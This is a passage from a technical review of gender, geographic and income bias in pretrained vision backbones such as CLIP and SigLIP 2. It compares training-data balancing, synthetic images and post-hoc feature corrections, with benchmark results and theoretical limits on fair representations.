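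A picture can show several people and carry many labels, so a four-row table can't cover every combination. M4 processes examples one at a time, keeping a running penalty for each imbalance that lowers the weight of pictures that would make that imbalance worse. On WebLI, it could meet the balance conditions within small tolerances while keeping 90% of the data.

The labels came from an image classifier and from searching the captions for particular words. The two sets of labels often differ. For one surfing picture, the classifier detected only a sport, while the caption also included the fact that the surfer was a man. M4 therefore treats the two sets separately and removes the correlations within and between them. If it merged them, a correlation in the pictures could hide one in the captions.

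### What balancing changed

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried two versions of the balanced data. The first balanced only gender and its links with occupations. The second also removed the links between gender and about 40 proxies generated by a language model, such as "computer" and "briefcase". Proxies matter because a model may learn to associate machines with men, and cockpits look like machines. The model could then associate pilots with men even if the data showed equal numbers of male and female pilots.

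| | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the original data | No improvement | Grew |
| Balancing gender and occupations | Fell | Fell |
| Balancing proxies as well | Helped further, especially in models with longer feature lists and more training | Made the correction less effective |
| When the model saw balanced data | The last data seen mattered most, even if it was only 10% of training | Total time on balanced data mattered, whether early or late |

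Proxies probably hurt the correction of association bias because M4 cannot satisfy every condition at once, so adding 40 objects makes the occupations harder to balance. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that balancing an incomplete list of proxies, as every list is, can strengthen the remaining links between gender and the prediction.

The timing result means that a developer with a finished model can correct most of its default towards men with a short final stage of balanced training, but a later stage of ordinary training would bring the default back. Reducing occupational stereotypes requires balanced data from the start. The difference may arise because the default depends on where just two words lie relative to pictures in general, which a small adjustment can change, whereas stereotypes involve many words and visual features.

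Balanced models recognised women and men about as well as the other models did. This helps with captions that mention a mother or a father, but it means the features still contain information about gender, which a classifier head trained on a skewed dataset could use. The bias tests were all zero-shot, so they did not show whether classifiers trained on these features would be fairer.

#### Effects on accuracy

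Balancing improved classification on average but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. The team traced both effects to a drop in the number of pictures of people, since balancing had removed about a quarter of those that software labelled "adult". Few ImageNet pictures have labels to do with people, while about 40% of COCO pictures have captions that mention them. Removing pictures of people at random had the same effects. Keeping the pictures but replacing words such as "female" with "person" largely avoided both effects.

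The loss also disappeared in a larger test that used the SigLIP training method, 10 billion examples and a filter to remove poorly matched pairs. Balancing raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the rate of finding the right COCO caption within five guesses from 86.0% to 87.1%. The comparison seems to rest on one model trained with balancing and one without, so these small gains may be due to chance, but there was no sign that balancing hurt performance.

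Most of the association bias remained in this test. The team gave each model one picture of a man and one of a woman and had it pick the person with a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between how often the model chose men and women fell from 38.8 points to 29.9 on FairFace, from 38.2 to 33.7 on UTKFace, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday photographs. On FairFace, this means the model chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time instead of 69%. The proxies were also balanced in this model's data, which may have limited the improvement.

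### SigLIP 2, a backbone trained on balanced data

Google then used these filtering techniques for SigLIP 2. Tschannen and colleagues report two fairness measures for it. The table compares three SigLIP 2 models with first-generation SigLIP models of the same size and resolution.

| Model | Representation bias, SigLIP | Representation bias, SigLIP 2 | Disparity, SigLIP | Disparity, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
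| B/16, 256 pixels | 35.6 | 19.4 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| L/16, 256 pixels | 35.5 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| So400m/14, 384 pixels | 33.9 | 7.5 | 29.2 | 28.1 |

For the L/16 model, representation bias fell by almost four-fifths, while disparity hardly changed. Disparity here is the largest difference in zero-shot accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street, so it concerns whether the model recognises soap or a stove in poorer homes. There is no reason to expect that balancing women and men in the training data would change this.

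Balancing is the most likely cause of the fall in representation bias, although SigLIP 2 also differs from SigLIP in many other ways, including extra training tasks and some non-English data. The added languages do not explain the fall, because an earlier multilingual SigLIP without balancing had a representation bias of 37.3. More data does not explain it either, since Wang and colleagues found a similar bias towards men in models trained on up to 100 billion examples.

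The smallest models (size B) kept more of the bias. Tschannen and colleagues note that larger models tend to have less of it, but the B models also went through an extra final training stage in which software selected the examples. Representation bias depends heavily on the last data a model is trained on, so that stage could have undone part of the balancing.

The SigLIP 2 report gives no figure for association bias, although the filters target it too. The published improvement is therefore limited to the bias that is easier to correct, and to gender. On UrbanCars, where the misleading cues are backgrounds and objects, Sarridis and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% for a first-generation SigLIP model and 73.6% for the largest SigLIP 2 model.

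### Balancing languages and places

Geographic balancing is harder, partly because developers often don't know where a picture comes from. Basu and colleagues, for example, relied on captions to identify the countries shown in web image collections. Language is an imperfect substitute for location, but it is much easier to detect.

Wang and colleagues increased the share of seven languages that were rare in the training data, including Swahili, Bengali and Maori, from 0.8% combined to 1% each. The models improved on tests in these languages and on tests of cultural diversity, but did slightly worse in common languages. Maori's share rose a thousandfold, from 0.001%. The extra examples were repeats of existing image-text pairs, so the model trained on those pairs more often, but the repetition added no new images of New Zealand.

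SigLIP 2 used a more cautious mix, with 90% of its training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. The L/16 model's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.2% on Dollar Street, and from 36.2% to 44.4% at identifying which world region a picture came from. But the income gap remained. Pouget and colleagues had narrowed the gap by about five points using translated captions from all languages, so a 10% share of non-English pairs may be too small to reduce it.

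The order of the training data also affects cultural coverage. Pouget and colleagues found that models trained first on English data remained weaker on cultural tests even after further training on global data, whereas models trained in the opposite order kept some of the benefit. Cultural coverage is therefore more like association bias than representation bias, and adding global data late works less well than including it from the start.

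### Leaving people out

A backbone trained only on images without people cannot learn from them to associate engineers with men. PASS, the collection of 1.4 million Flickr photographs without people, was designed mainly to protect privacy and avoid problematic images, but researchers can also use it to test how much a backbone loses when trained without images of people.

Leaving people out of the pretraining images, as PASS does, reduced performance only slightly. Asano and colleagues built a comparison set by the same process but kept the people, who appeared in 57% of its pictures. Most results for the two sets were within two points of each other. After fine-tuning for object detection on COCO, backbones pretrained on PASS and ImageNet both scored 55.5 at detecting people. The loss was clearer when the backbone stayed frozen and the classifier had only four examples per class. In that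 setting, the score on a set of everyday objects that includes people was 57.6 without people in pretraining and 59.8 with them.

PASS contains no pictures of people, so a team that uses it to pretrain a classifier for such pictures has to teach the model about people from its own data, and any skew in that data can still bias the classifier. PASS also keeps the geographic skew of Flickr, and its design does not remove shortcuts such as backgrounds or camera types. It has no captions, so a backbone trained on it alone cannot do zero-shot classification. It makes most sense for products that don't involve people, such as a classifier for plants or machine parts.

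### Filling gaps with generated pictures

Image generators can supply pictures that balancing the existing data cannot, such as more images of female engineers. But they were also trained on web data, so they may reproduce its biases. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that the generator Stable Diffusion often put water in the background when prompted for a waterbird on land.

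Fine-tuning the generator on real pictures from each group reduced this problem. The researchers then generated 5,000 pictures per group, kept the best 75%, and trained a ResNet-50 on them. They froze the backbone before training the last layer on the real data, because that data was still skewed. On the original Waterbirds and CelebA data, the results were comparable to those of established correction methods. When 99.9% of the real pictures followed the misleading pattern, the synthetic pictures worked better. The ResNet had already been pretrained on ImageNet, so the synthetic pictures added a second stage of pretraining rather than replacing the first.

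In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to detecting COVID-19 in chest CT scans. They generated 40,000 scans, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect predictions, and the groups are the ten combinations of sex and age group.

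| Training data | Average score | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real scans | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| All real scans mixed with synthetic ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Synthetic scans first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The paper describes the last row as a hundredfold saving in real data, but this overstates the saving because the generator was trained on 62,829 other real scans. Those scans also seem to have been the test set, so the synthetic scans could have passed on information about the test patients.

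A comparison between two synthetic sets is more convincing because the same generator produced both. Pretraining on the balanced set gave scores about 0.12 higher than pretraining on the one that copied the real mix of patients. It is unclear how well the balancing worked for age, though, because in similar synthetic sets a separate classifier identified the intended age group only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

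Both methods need group labels. *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by using the backbone's own features to find where the training data is sparse. After each round of training, its method, BRIDGE, measures how far each picture's features lie from those of its 100 nearest neighbours. It picks 500 fairly isolated pictures, skipping the most isolated 1% because many are corrupt or too odd to copy well, and uses a generator to make five variants of each. Training then continues on the enlarged set.

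Across five small collections, BRIDGE raised average linear-probe accuracy by 2.4 to 10.6 points over the standard method. On 10,000 pictures from PASS, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 39.9%. BRIDGE also received about 1.5 times as many training updates in these tests. With equal numbers of updates, the gain was 2.0 to 2.8 points.

BRIDGE has not yet been shown to reduce demographic bias. Its tests measured average accuracy on things such as cars, flowers and pets, not gaps between groups of people. An unusual camera angle can also make a picture isolated, and a stereotype that appears in thousands of pictures would not look isolated.

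### Who can use these remedies

Only the organisation that trains a backbone can balance its data from the start. The models in *CLIP the Bias* were small, and each took about 1.3 days to train on 64 of Google's older chips, which a well-funded university group might manage. SigLIP 2 used larger networks and processed 40 billion examples, 40 times as many as those models did. The WebLI dataset is also private, so outsiders cannot repeat or check the balancing.

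A company that can afford some further training could try a short final stage on balanced image–text pairs. At the scale of those small models, the final 10% of training would take about three hours on the same 64 chips. This stage would need gender labels for the pairs and would mainly correct representation bias. Hospitals and other organisations that train specialised backbones are in a better position, since they control the data and can often ask patients for the relevant group labels.

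Teams that can't pretrain their own backbone can only choose among finished ones. Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining data was a significant predictor of a CLIP model's intrinsic bias, so these teams have reason to check how developers selected and balanced the data. For zero-shot use, switching from SigLIP to SigLIP 2 is an easy improvement, because the architecture is the same and users only have to replace the weights and the tokenizer. A team with its own classifier head would have to retrain it on the new features, and should compare the old and new classifiers group by group before assuming the new one is fairer.

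## Can the bias be corrected after pretraining?

A team that downloads a pretrained backbone can't rebalance its pretraining data, but it can change the images it uses to train its own classifier, or how it trains on them. It can also remove information about gender, race or age from the backbone's features before the classifier uses them. Both approaches have reduced bias in tests, but they often reduce accuracy somewhat, and most methods need group labels for the training images.

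### Changing the mix of task images

The simplest correction is to fine-tune on images that are less skewed than those the classifier will be used on. Wang and Russakovsky tried this with the CelebA label for bags under the eyes. Women made up 20% of the people with bags in their test images. They took a backbone pretrained without labels and fully fine-tuned it on 1,024 images, raising women's share of the people with bags in that training set to 30% and then 40%. They did this either by bringing in different images or by keeping the same images and giving some of them more weight.

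| Women's share of people with bags | New images: AUC | New images: false positive rate gap | Reweighted: AUC | Reweighted: false positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Reweighting requires no new images, but it helps less than adding them. If 20 of the 100 people with bags in the data are women, each woman must count about 1.7 times as much as each man to raise women's share to 30%, and 2.7 times as much to raise it to 40%. The model still learns from the same 20 women, which may be why new images work better. With only 128 training images, the share had to change more to reduce the gap.

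Wang and Russakovsky set each threshold so that the classifier applied the label as often as it was true. Since the AUC barely changed, the total number of false positives probably stayed about the same, and much of the reduction in the gap came from shifting them from men to women rather than from eliminating them.

On COCO's more varied pictures, the gap shrank less steadily as the mix changed, but some mix always reduced it. For chairs, which the researchers had made more common with men, raising women's share from 20% to 40% cut the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 and left the AUC at 0.84.

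The same approach works for underrepresentation. In the Dollar Street experiment, doubling the share of Dollar Street images in the fine-tuning set, by swapping in about 13, raised the ImageNet backbone's accuracy from 8.4% to 21.7%. The backbone pretrained on GeoDE had reached only 13.1% with the original mix, so changing a few fine-tuning images helped more than changing the backbone. Accuracy was still low for a test that accepts any of five guesses.

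The CelebA results were more mixed. Wang and Russakovsky raised the rarer type's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30% to test whether a backbone that had never learned this type could catch up with one that had. It caught up for 6 of 12 pairs of types with 128 images, and for 8 of 12 with 1,024.

All these experiments used full fine-tuning. On a frozen backbone, balanced data may not be enough, as the yellow-square tests showed.

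A team can also fine-tune only part of a model. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on celebrity pictures that went against gender stereotypes, then tested how well it identified people's gender in scenes with two people. Updating only the text encoder cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 30 points to 17, while updating only the image encoder cut it to 8. Updating the image encoder raised average accuracy by two points, to 58%, which implies that accuracy fell from about 71% to 62% for women while it rose for men.

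### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Fixed weights require the team to decide in advance how much each group should count. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts the weights during training instead. It comes from the 2019 paper that introduced the Waterbirds test. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the few waterbirds on land hardly affect it. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

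minimise the largest value, over all groups g, of L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss in group g. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight q(g) and updates it at every step:

new q(g) = q(g) × exp(η × L(g)) ÷ (sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights of 25% and have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5. With η = 1, one update raises the last group's weight to 54% and lowers the others to 15–16%. The network then trains mainly on the last group until that group's loss falls.

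A large network can memorise its training images, however, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. Group DRO then has no high-loss group to prioritise, even if the network still fails on new images of waterbirds on land. Group DRO therefore needs something that limits memorisation, such as a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting, takes less compute. The team first trains a classifier as usual, then freezes all but the final layer and retrains that layer on a small set in which the groups are balanced. As with any frozen backbone, this works only if some combination of the features separates the bird from the background.

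Kirichenko and colleagues showed that this can be enough to overcome a spurious correlation. Wang and Russakovsky point out that those experiments on CelebA had about 130,000 images available, while many teams have only hundreds or a few thousand.

Tan and colleagues later tested both methods under the same conditions in a benchmark called NH-Fair, comparing each with carefully tuned ordinary training. On Waterbirds, they measured how much the background changed the classifier's chance of recognising a bird, averaged over the two types of bird. The difference was 33 points with ordinary training and almost the same with Group DRO, but 2 points with last-layer retraining, which also raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8%.

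Group DRO may perform better than the benchmark suggests. Tan and colleagues chose between versions of each method by overall accuracy on each background, which can hide failures on a rare combination such as waterbirds on land.

Last-layer retraining was less useful for social groups. On the six datasets of faces, people and skin conditions, it barely changed overall performance or made it worse, and on FairFace performance fell by 3.6 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to correct for than differences between social groups, and they advise against judging fairness methods mainly on Waterbirds.

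### Removing a direction from the features

The other route leaves the task's images alone and edits the features. Its basic tool is projection, which removes the direction along which two groups differ:

cleaned x = x − (x · a) × a

where x is the feature list and a is a direction of length 1.

Suppose a backbone has two features. Face is 1 for men and −1 for women, and tie is 1 for people wearing a tie and −1 for everyone else. Half of the people in the team's pictures are men, and 80% of the men and 5% of the women wear ties.

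Deleting the face feature does not remove all gender information, because wearing a tie is correlated with gender. Guessing "man" for everyone with a tie and "woman" for everyone else would still be right 87.5% of the time.

Projection can account for both features. The average man is at (1, 0.6) and the average woman is at (−1, −0.9). The difference between them is (2, 1.5), and dividing it by its length, 2.5, gives a = (0.8, 0.6). For a man with a tie, x · a = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and subtracting 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−0.12, 0.16). The cleaned pictures all lie on one line, so a single number gives the position of each picture.

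| Picture | Original features | Cleaned features | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with tie | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 |
| Man without tie | (1, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) | −1.4 |
| Woman with tie | (−1, 1) | (−0.84, 1.12) | 1.4 |
| Woman without tie | (−1, −1) | (0.12, −0.16) | −0.2 |

Men and women now have the same average position, −0.12, so a standard linear probe trained to predict gender would learn nothing. But a cut-off at 0 separates people with ties from those without, which again gives the right gender 87.5% of the time. A classifier that can use several cut-offs predicts everyone's gender correctly, because each of the four positions belongs to only one gender.

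No method could prevent this completely and still detect ties, since wearing a tie says a lot about gender in these pictures. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that puts a number on the conflict:

error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference in how common the label is − difference in how often the classifier predicts it

Ties are 75 percentage points more common among the men. A tie detector that satisfied demographic parity would therefore have error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 75%, for example 37.5% in each.

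### Training the features to separate

Projection takes the features as they are. FairSplit, the method that Shkabrii and colleagues propose, trains the network to gather gender information in some features and keeps those features from the classifier. For each feature, it calculates

b = V(group) ÷ (V(class) + V(group))

where V(class) is how much the feature varies among images with the same label, and V(group) is how much it varies among people of the same gender. A feature with V(class) = 2 and V(group) = 6 scores 0.75. It differs little among smiling people but a lot among women, so it probably reflects smiling more than gender. The classifier receives only features that score above 0.5. The training loss also penalises any statistical dependence between those features and gender, and rewards it in the features that the classifier doesn't see.

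Shkabrii and colleagues tested FairSplit on CelebA's "attractive" label, which annotators gave to women much more often than to men. A conventionally trained ResNet-18 predicted the label at rates that differed by 52.8 percentage points between the two genders. FairSplit cut the difference to 18.3 points, but average precision, which measures how well the model ranks positive examples, fell from 84.5% to 80.4%. The best rival method did nearly as well, with a difference of 20.4 points at similar precision.

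The method also works on frozen backbones when a small network is trained on top of their features. With DINOv2, the difference in how often the model predicted high cheekbones fell from 28.7 to 15.2 percentage points, but average precision also fell, from 94.4% to 90.7%. Shkabrii and colleagues also tested the selected features on a second task, which the next section covers.

Correcting the bias lowers average precision more when the label is more strongly tied to gender. In a controlled test on smiling, average precision fell by 0.9 points when the groups' true rates of smiling differed by 5 points, and by 6.7 points when they differed by 45.

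As in the tie example, gender remains in the features. On frozen CLIP, a linear probe identified gender from the selected features only 50% to 64% of the time, compared with about 98% for ordinarily trained features. But a small non-linear network identified it 89% to 97% of the time. FairSplit's guarantee covers only classifiers with a linear final layer. With a non-linear one, the difference in predictions for the "attractive" label rose from 18.3 to 23.1 points, still far below the 53.7 points of ordinary training.

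### Hiding the sensitive information in noise

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the backbone frozen and adds two sets of small trainable modules to its layers, one to learn the task and the other to learn the sensitive attribute. It limits the size of the sensitive features, adds random noise to them and gives them to the classifier alongside the task features. A penalty on differences in the groups' prediction rates counteracts some of the sensitive information left in the task features.

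In smile detection, the difference in prediction rates between genders fell from 16.4 points to 9.1, while accuracy rose from 89.6% to 93.1%. The accuracy gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, since a rival method, FairViT, also reached 93.1%, though with a difference of 15.7 points. The improvement was smaller on other tasks. In gender prediction, the difference between age groups fell only from 19.5 points to 18.2.

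Much of the gain seems to come from the penalty, the simplest part of the method. With only the task modules and the penalty, the difference for smiles fell to 11.1 points. For big noses, with age as the sensitive attribute, this version had slightly smaller gaps than the full method, but its accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

The noise also hides less about gender than it first appears to. Tang and colleagues trained a network, the attacker, to recover gender from the features. It scored 52% on the combined features, close to guessing, but 68% on the task features alone, which the combined features include unchanged. The low score therefore reflects the attacker's difficulty in ignoring noise more than a lack of information about gender. Averaging 50 noisy versions of a picture's sensitive features, which makes the noise about seven times smaller, raised the attacker's accuracy to 92.5%.

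### Correcting CLIP without training

If a model has a text encoder, researchers can find a gender direction without labelled pictures. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" into versions that specify a man and versions that specify a woman. They average the text features for each gender and subtract one average from the other to get the direction to remove. Some older methods removed everything that the two sets of features span, which includes much of the meaning of "doctor".

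Lian and colleagues also remove only part of the direction. Take a feature list of length 1 with a component of 0.6 along the gender direction and 0.8 at right angles to it. Removing the gender component completely, then restoring the length to 1, leaves a list whose similarity to the original is 0.80. Their formula instead chooses the point where

share of the gender component kept = loss of similarity ÷ loss of similarity under complete removal

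Here the formula directly gives a gender component of 0.24, or 40% of the original, with no training. Similarity then falls by 40% of 0.20, or 0.08, so the corrected list has a similarity of 0.92 to the original list.

| Test of CLIP | Performance before | Performance after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding pictures, Flickr30K | 91.0 | 90.4 | 20.3 | 11.8 |
| Finding pictures, COCO | 83.8 | 81.1 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
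| Hair colour, CelebA | 54.0 | 56.5 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| Occupations, FACET | 70.8 | 70.7 | 49.8 | 47.5 |

For image retrieval, performance is how often the correct image is among the first five results, and bias is MaxSkew multiplied by 100. For classification, performance is an F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, and bias is the gap in points between groups for the worst class.

The correction nearly halves the skew in one search test but barely improves classification of occupations. CLIP may fail to recognise a woman as a doctor because she is partly hidden or in an unusual setting, and removing a gender direction doesn't help with that. Tan and colleagues found similarly small effects for two other CLIP corrections, FairerCLIP and SFID. On CelebA's wavy-hair label, the accuracy gap between women and men was 16.0 points. FairerCLIP reduced it to 15.6 and SFID to 13.7, and both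 lowered overall accuracy.

Sparse autoencoders offer a more targeted way to edit features. An and colleagues switch off the entries linked to gender, rebuild the features, and mix them with the originals. In a smaller CLIP model, editing the text encoder lowered the skew in searches for occupations to 0.16, compared with 0.22 for the image encoder, but in a larger CLIP model, editing the image encoder worked better. Lian and colleagues got the best results by correcting both encoders. Because the best choice varied, a team should test each option on its own model.

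### How the methods compare with equal tuning

Researchers who propose a method usually tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. In NH-Fair, Tan and colleagues gave every combination of method and dataset 100 to 200 rounds of tuning and averaged the results over five runs. They checked whether each method did better or worse than ordinary training for each of two groups. The table shows how many datasets had each outcome on the test images.

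| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-served group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-served group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random changes to training images) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL (gives images with the same label similar features across groups) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LAFTR (trains features from which an adversary cannot predict the group) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
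| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MCDP (penalises differences in the groups' scores) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg (penalises a chosen fairness gap) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All 13 methods | 29 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

Many of these differences are tiny and could be due to chance, but the specialised methods clearly don't beat ordinary training reliably. Ordinary training ranked fourth on results for the worse-served group, behind RandAugment, FSCL and a sampling method called Bias Mimicking.

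RandAugment, which randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images, was not designed as a fairness method. Tan and colleagues recommend trying it first, which is reasonable because it needs no group labels and did not lower accuracy for either group. However, the accuracy gap between groups grew on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group gained more, so their claim that RandAugment consistently improves parity is too strong.

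Results on validation images, which teams use to choose between versions of a model, did not reliably predict results on test images. Last-layer retraining did better for both groups on the validation images of all seven datasets, but on the test images of only two. A team should keep a test set that it has not used to choose or adjust the correction.

### When equal scores mean worse results for everyone

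A method can close a gap by improving results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the other. Critics call the second levelling down. NH-Fair has clear examples because Tan and colleagues report the worse-served group's results as well as the gap.

On skin-lesion images, MCDP narrowed the gap in AUC between younger and older patients from 4.1 points to 3.1. The two groups' rates of predicted cancer were less than half a point apart, which is an excellent result by demographic parity. But diagnosis became less accurate for both groups, with AUC falling from 84.7 to 80.3 for the worse-served age group and from 88.8 to 83.4 for the other.

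On CelebA's wavy-hair label, the same method cut the difference in prediction rates from 33 points to 7, and accuracy fell by about six points for each gender. The main results for FairSplit and FairNVT give overall scores and gaps, so readers can't tell from them whether either group did worse. For their main comparisons, Shkabrii and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the baseline's score on validation images. This rule allows some loss of performance for every group.

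Tan and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, fairness without harm, under which a model may not perform worse for any group than it would with ordinary training. This is a sensible default for diagnosis, because a missed cancer does the same damage whichever group the patient belongs to.

The standard can be too strict in other cases, because a shortcut may have raised the better-served group's score. If most people with bags under their eyes in the test images are men, guessing from gender helps the classifier find those men, and a correction that stops this will lose some correct answers. Accuracy also matters less for a label such as "attractive", where matching the annotators means repeating their preferences. In either case, a team needs each group's error rates before and after the correction to judge whether the loss is acceptable.

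### What each correction requires

| Correction | Group labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New task images | Needed to set the mix | More images, and weights that the team can fine-tune |
| Reweighting | Needed for the training images | Some examples of every group |
| Group DRO | Needed for the training images | A limit on memorisation |
| Last-layer retraining | Needed for a small balanced set | Features that separate the real cue from the misleading one |
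| RandAugment | None | Changes that do not alter the label |
| FairSplit | Needed in training, not in use | Training of the backbone or a small network on top of it |
| FairNVT | Needed in training, not in use | Access to the backbone's layers, and noise in use |
| Closed-form correction | None | A text encoder, and words for the groups |
| Sparse autoencoder | Needed to find the entries, not to train | Features to edit |

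Errors in the labels can cancel the benefit. When Shkabrii and colleagues removed 30% of the gender labels, FairSplit still cut the difference for the "attractive" label from 52.8 points to 28.0. The result was about the same when 10% of the gender labels were wrong instead of missing, but with 30% wrong, FairSplit no longer reduced the difference. Corrections based on perceived race may be vulnerable to this problem, because annotators often disagree about it.

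Teams without group labels can still use RandAugment or, for CLIP-type models, the closed-form correction. But they need group labels for at least a test set to find out whether the correction helped and whom it affected.

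## Do corrections carry over to other tasks and populations?

Researchers usually test a correction on the task and the kind of pictures they designed it for. But a backbone serves many tasks, so correcting its features once for every team to build on would save a lot of work. It is mathematically impossible to guarantee completely that this is safe. In experiments, some corrections have carried over, mostly to similar tasks on similar pictures.

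### What corrected features cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) asked whether a fixed set of features can guarantee demographic parity for any classifier built on it. They conclude that if two tasks draw on differently distributed populations, no features can guarantee parity on both for every non-trivial classifier, meaning one that doesn't give everyone the same answer.

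To see how parity can fail, suppose corrected features sort pictures into two cells, and a classifier assigns its label to every picture in cell 1.

| | Women in cell 1 | Women in cell 2 | Men in cell 1 | Men in cell 2 | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| New population | 70% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 30 points |

In the original population, gender cannot be predicted from the cells, so the correction looks perfect. In the new population, the same classifier, using the same features, assigns the label to 70% of the women and 40% of the men, only because the people in the pictures are different. Assigning the label to cell 2 instead also produces a 30-point gap.

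The proof uses an extreme version of this. A nontrivial classifier must give some people in one group a different answer from some people in the other. In a population made up of only those people, the gap between the groups is 100 points.

The result is narrower than the summary suggests, because the proof shows that every non-trivial classifier breaks parity in some population, not in every new one. In the example, parity would still hold if women and men had both moved from 50/50 to 60/40. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a correction will fail at a particular company or hospital, but it does mean that nobody can promise in advance that it won't.

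A guarantee of equalized odds can fail when the task changes, even if the population stays the same. Lechner and colleagues consider two different labels, at least one of which is more common in one group. They prove that if the features allow a perfect classifier for each label, they also allow a classifier that violates equalized odds on at least one of the two tasks. For example, a lipstick detector used to predict who is smiling would identify a larger share of the smiling women than of the smiling men.

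The result covers every classifier that anyone could build, including ones designed to discriminate. This is its main limit, because no sensible team would build those, and a team that trains for accuracy may get much fairer results than the worst case.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that two sets of features can each be fair alone but completely unfair together. Suppose one feature is a coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and a second has the same value for men and the opposite value for women. Each feature is 1 for half the men and half the women, so neither reveals gender on its own. But the two match only for men, so together they identify everyone's gender. A team that combines corrected features with patient records or a second backbone could undo the correction in this way.

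### An approximate guarantee

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, worked out what features can guarantee for unknown tasks if the population does not change. Their guarantee uses two numbers. One, α, measures how much the features reveal about the group, and the other, β, measures how far they fall short of predicting the label:

best balanced accuracy at guessing the group = 1/2 + α/2

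best balanced accuracy at predicting the label = 1 − β/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on people with the attribute and on people without it, so guessing scores 50%. The features contain no information about the group when α is 0, and they predict the label perfectly when β is 0.

The demographic parity gap of any classifier built on the features is then at most α. For six other measures, including equalized odds, the limit is

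gap ≤ C × max(α, β)

where C depends on the measure, the sizes of the groups and how common the label is in each.

Equalized odds needs a small β as well as a small α because features that don't reveal gender in the whole population can still reveal it among, say, people who are smiling. A classifier could then miss more smiling men than smiling women. The better the features predict smiling, the smaller this difference can be.

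Hiding the group makes a label harder to detect when the label is more common in one group. In the earlier example about ties, 80% of the men and 5% of the women wore one. If features hid gender completely, β would be at least 0.58 under the formula that Shen and colleagues derive. No classifier could then detect ties with a balanced accuracy above 71%.

The limits can also be too loose to help. On US census data for predicting income, the guarantee capped the parity gap between women and men at 14.6 points, and the actual gap was 2.9. For true positive rates, the cap was 100 points, which rules out nothing, and the actual gap was 3.8.

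### Reusing corrected features for a new task

Shen and colleagues also tested whether their features made classifiers fairer on unknown tasks in practice. They trained a network to recognise individuals in about 3.1 million face photographs, with a penalty for differences between the features of women and men. They then trained classifiers on these features to predict CelebA labels that had not been used to train the network. The table compares the results with those of a network trained without the penalty.

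| Label | Balanced accuracy, ordinary (%) | Balanced accuracy, corrected (%) | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, corrected | True positive rate gap, ordinary | True positive rate gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 91.6 | 94.0 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 24.0 | 8.6 |
| Blond hair | 91.8 | 91.2 | 29.8 | 18.8 | 33.0 | 17.6 |
| Moustache | 90.5 | 90.1 | 27.0 | 11.5 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Lipstick | 89.9 | 78.8 | 88.9 | 51.1 | 58.7 | 24.9 |

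The parity gap shrank for all ten labels that the classifiers predicted best, four of which are shown here. Accuracy fell little or not at all for most of them, but it fell 11 points for lipstick, as expected from the theory for a label so closely tied to gender. These results are encouraging because the CelebA pictures came from a different collection and the labels were varied, but all the tasks involved faces.

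The correction also did more damage to the network's performance on its original task. When searching a large gallery for another picture of the same person, its top match was correct 34.3% of the time, down from 49.9%. Shen and colleagues call the loss minor, but it would probably matter to a company that sells face recognition. The correction hid gender only partly, as the best attacker still predicted it with 75.7% balanced accuracy, down from 97.3%.

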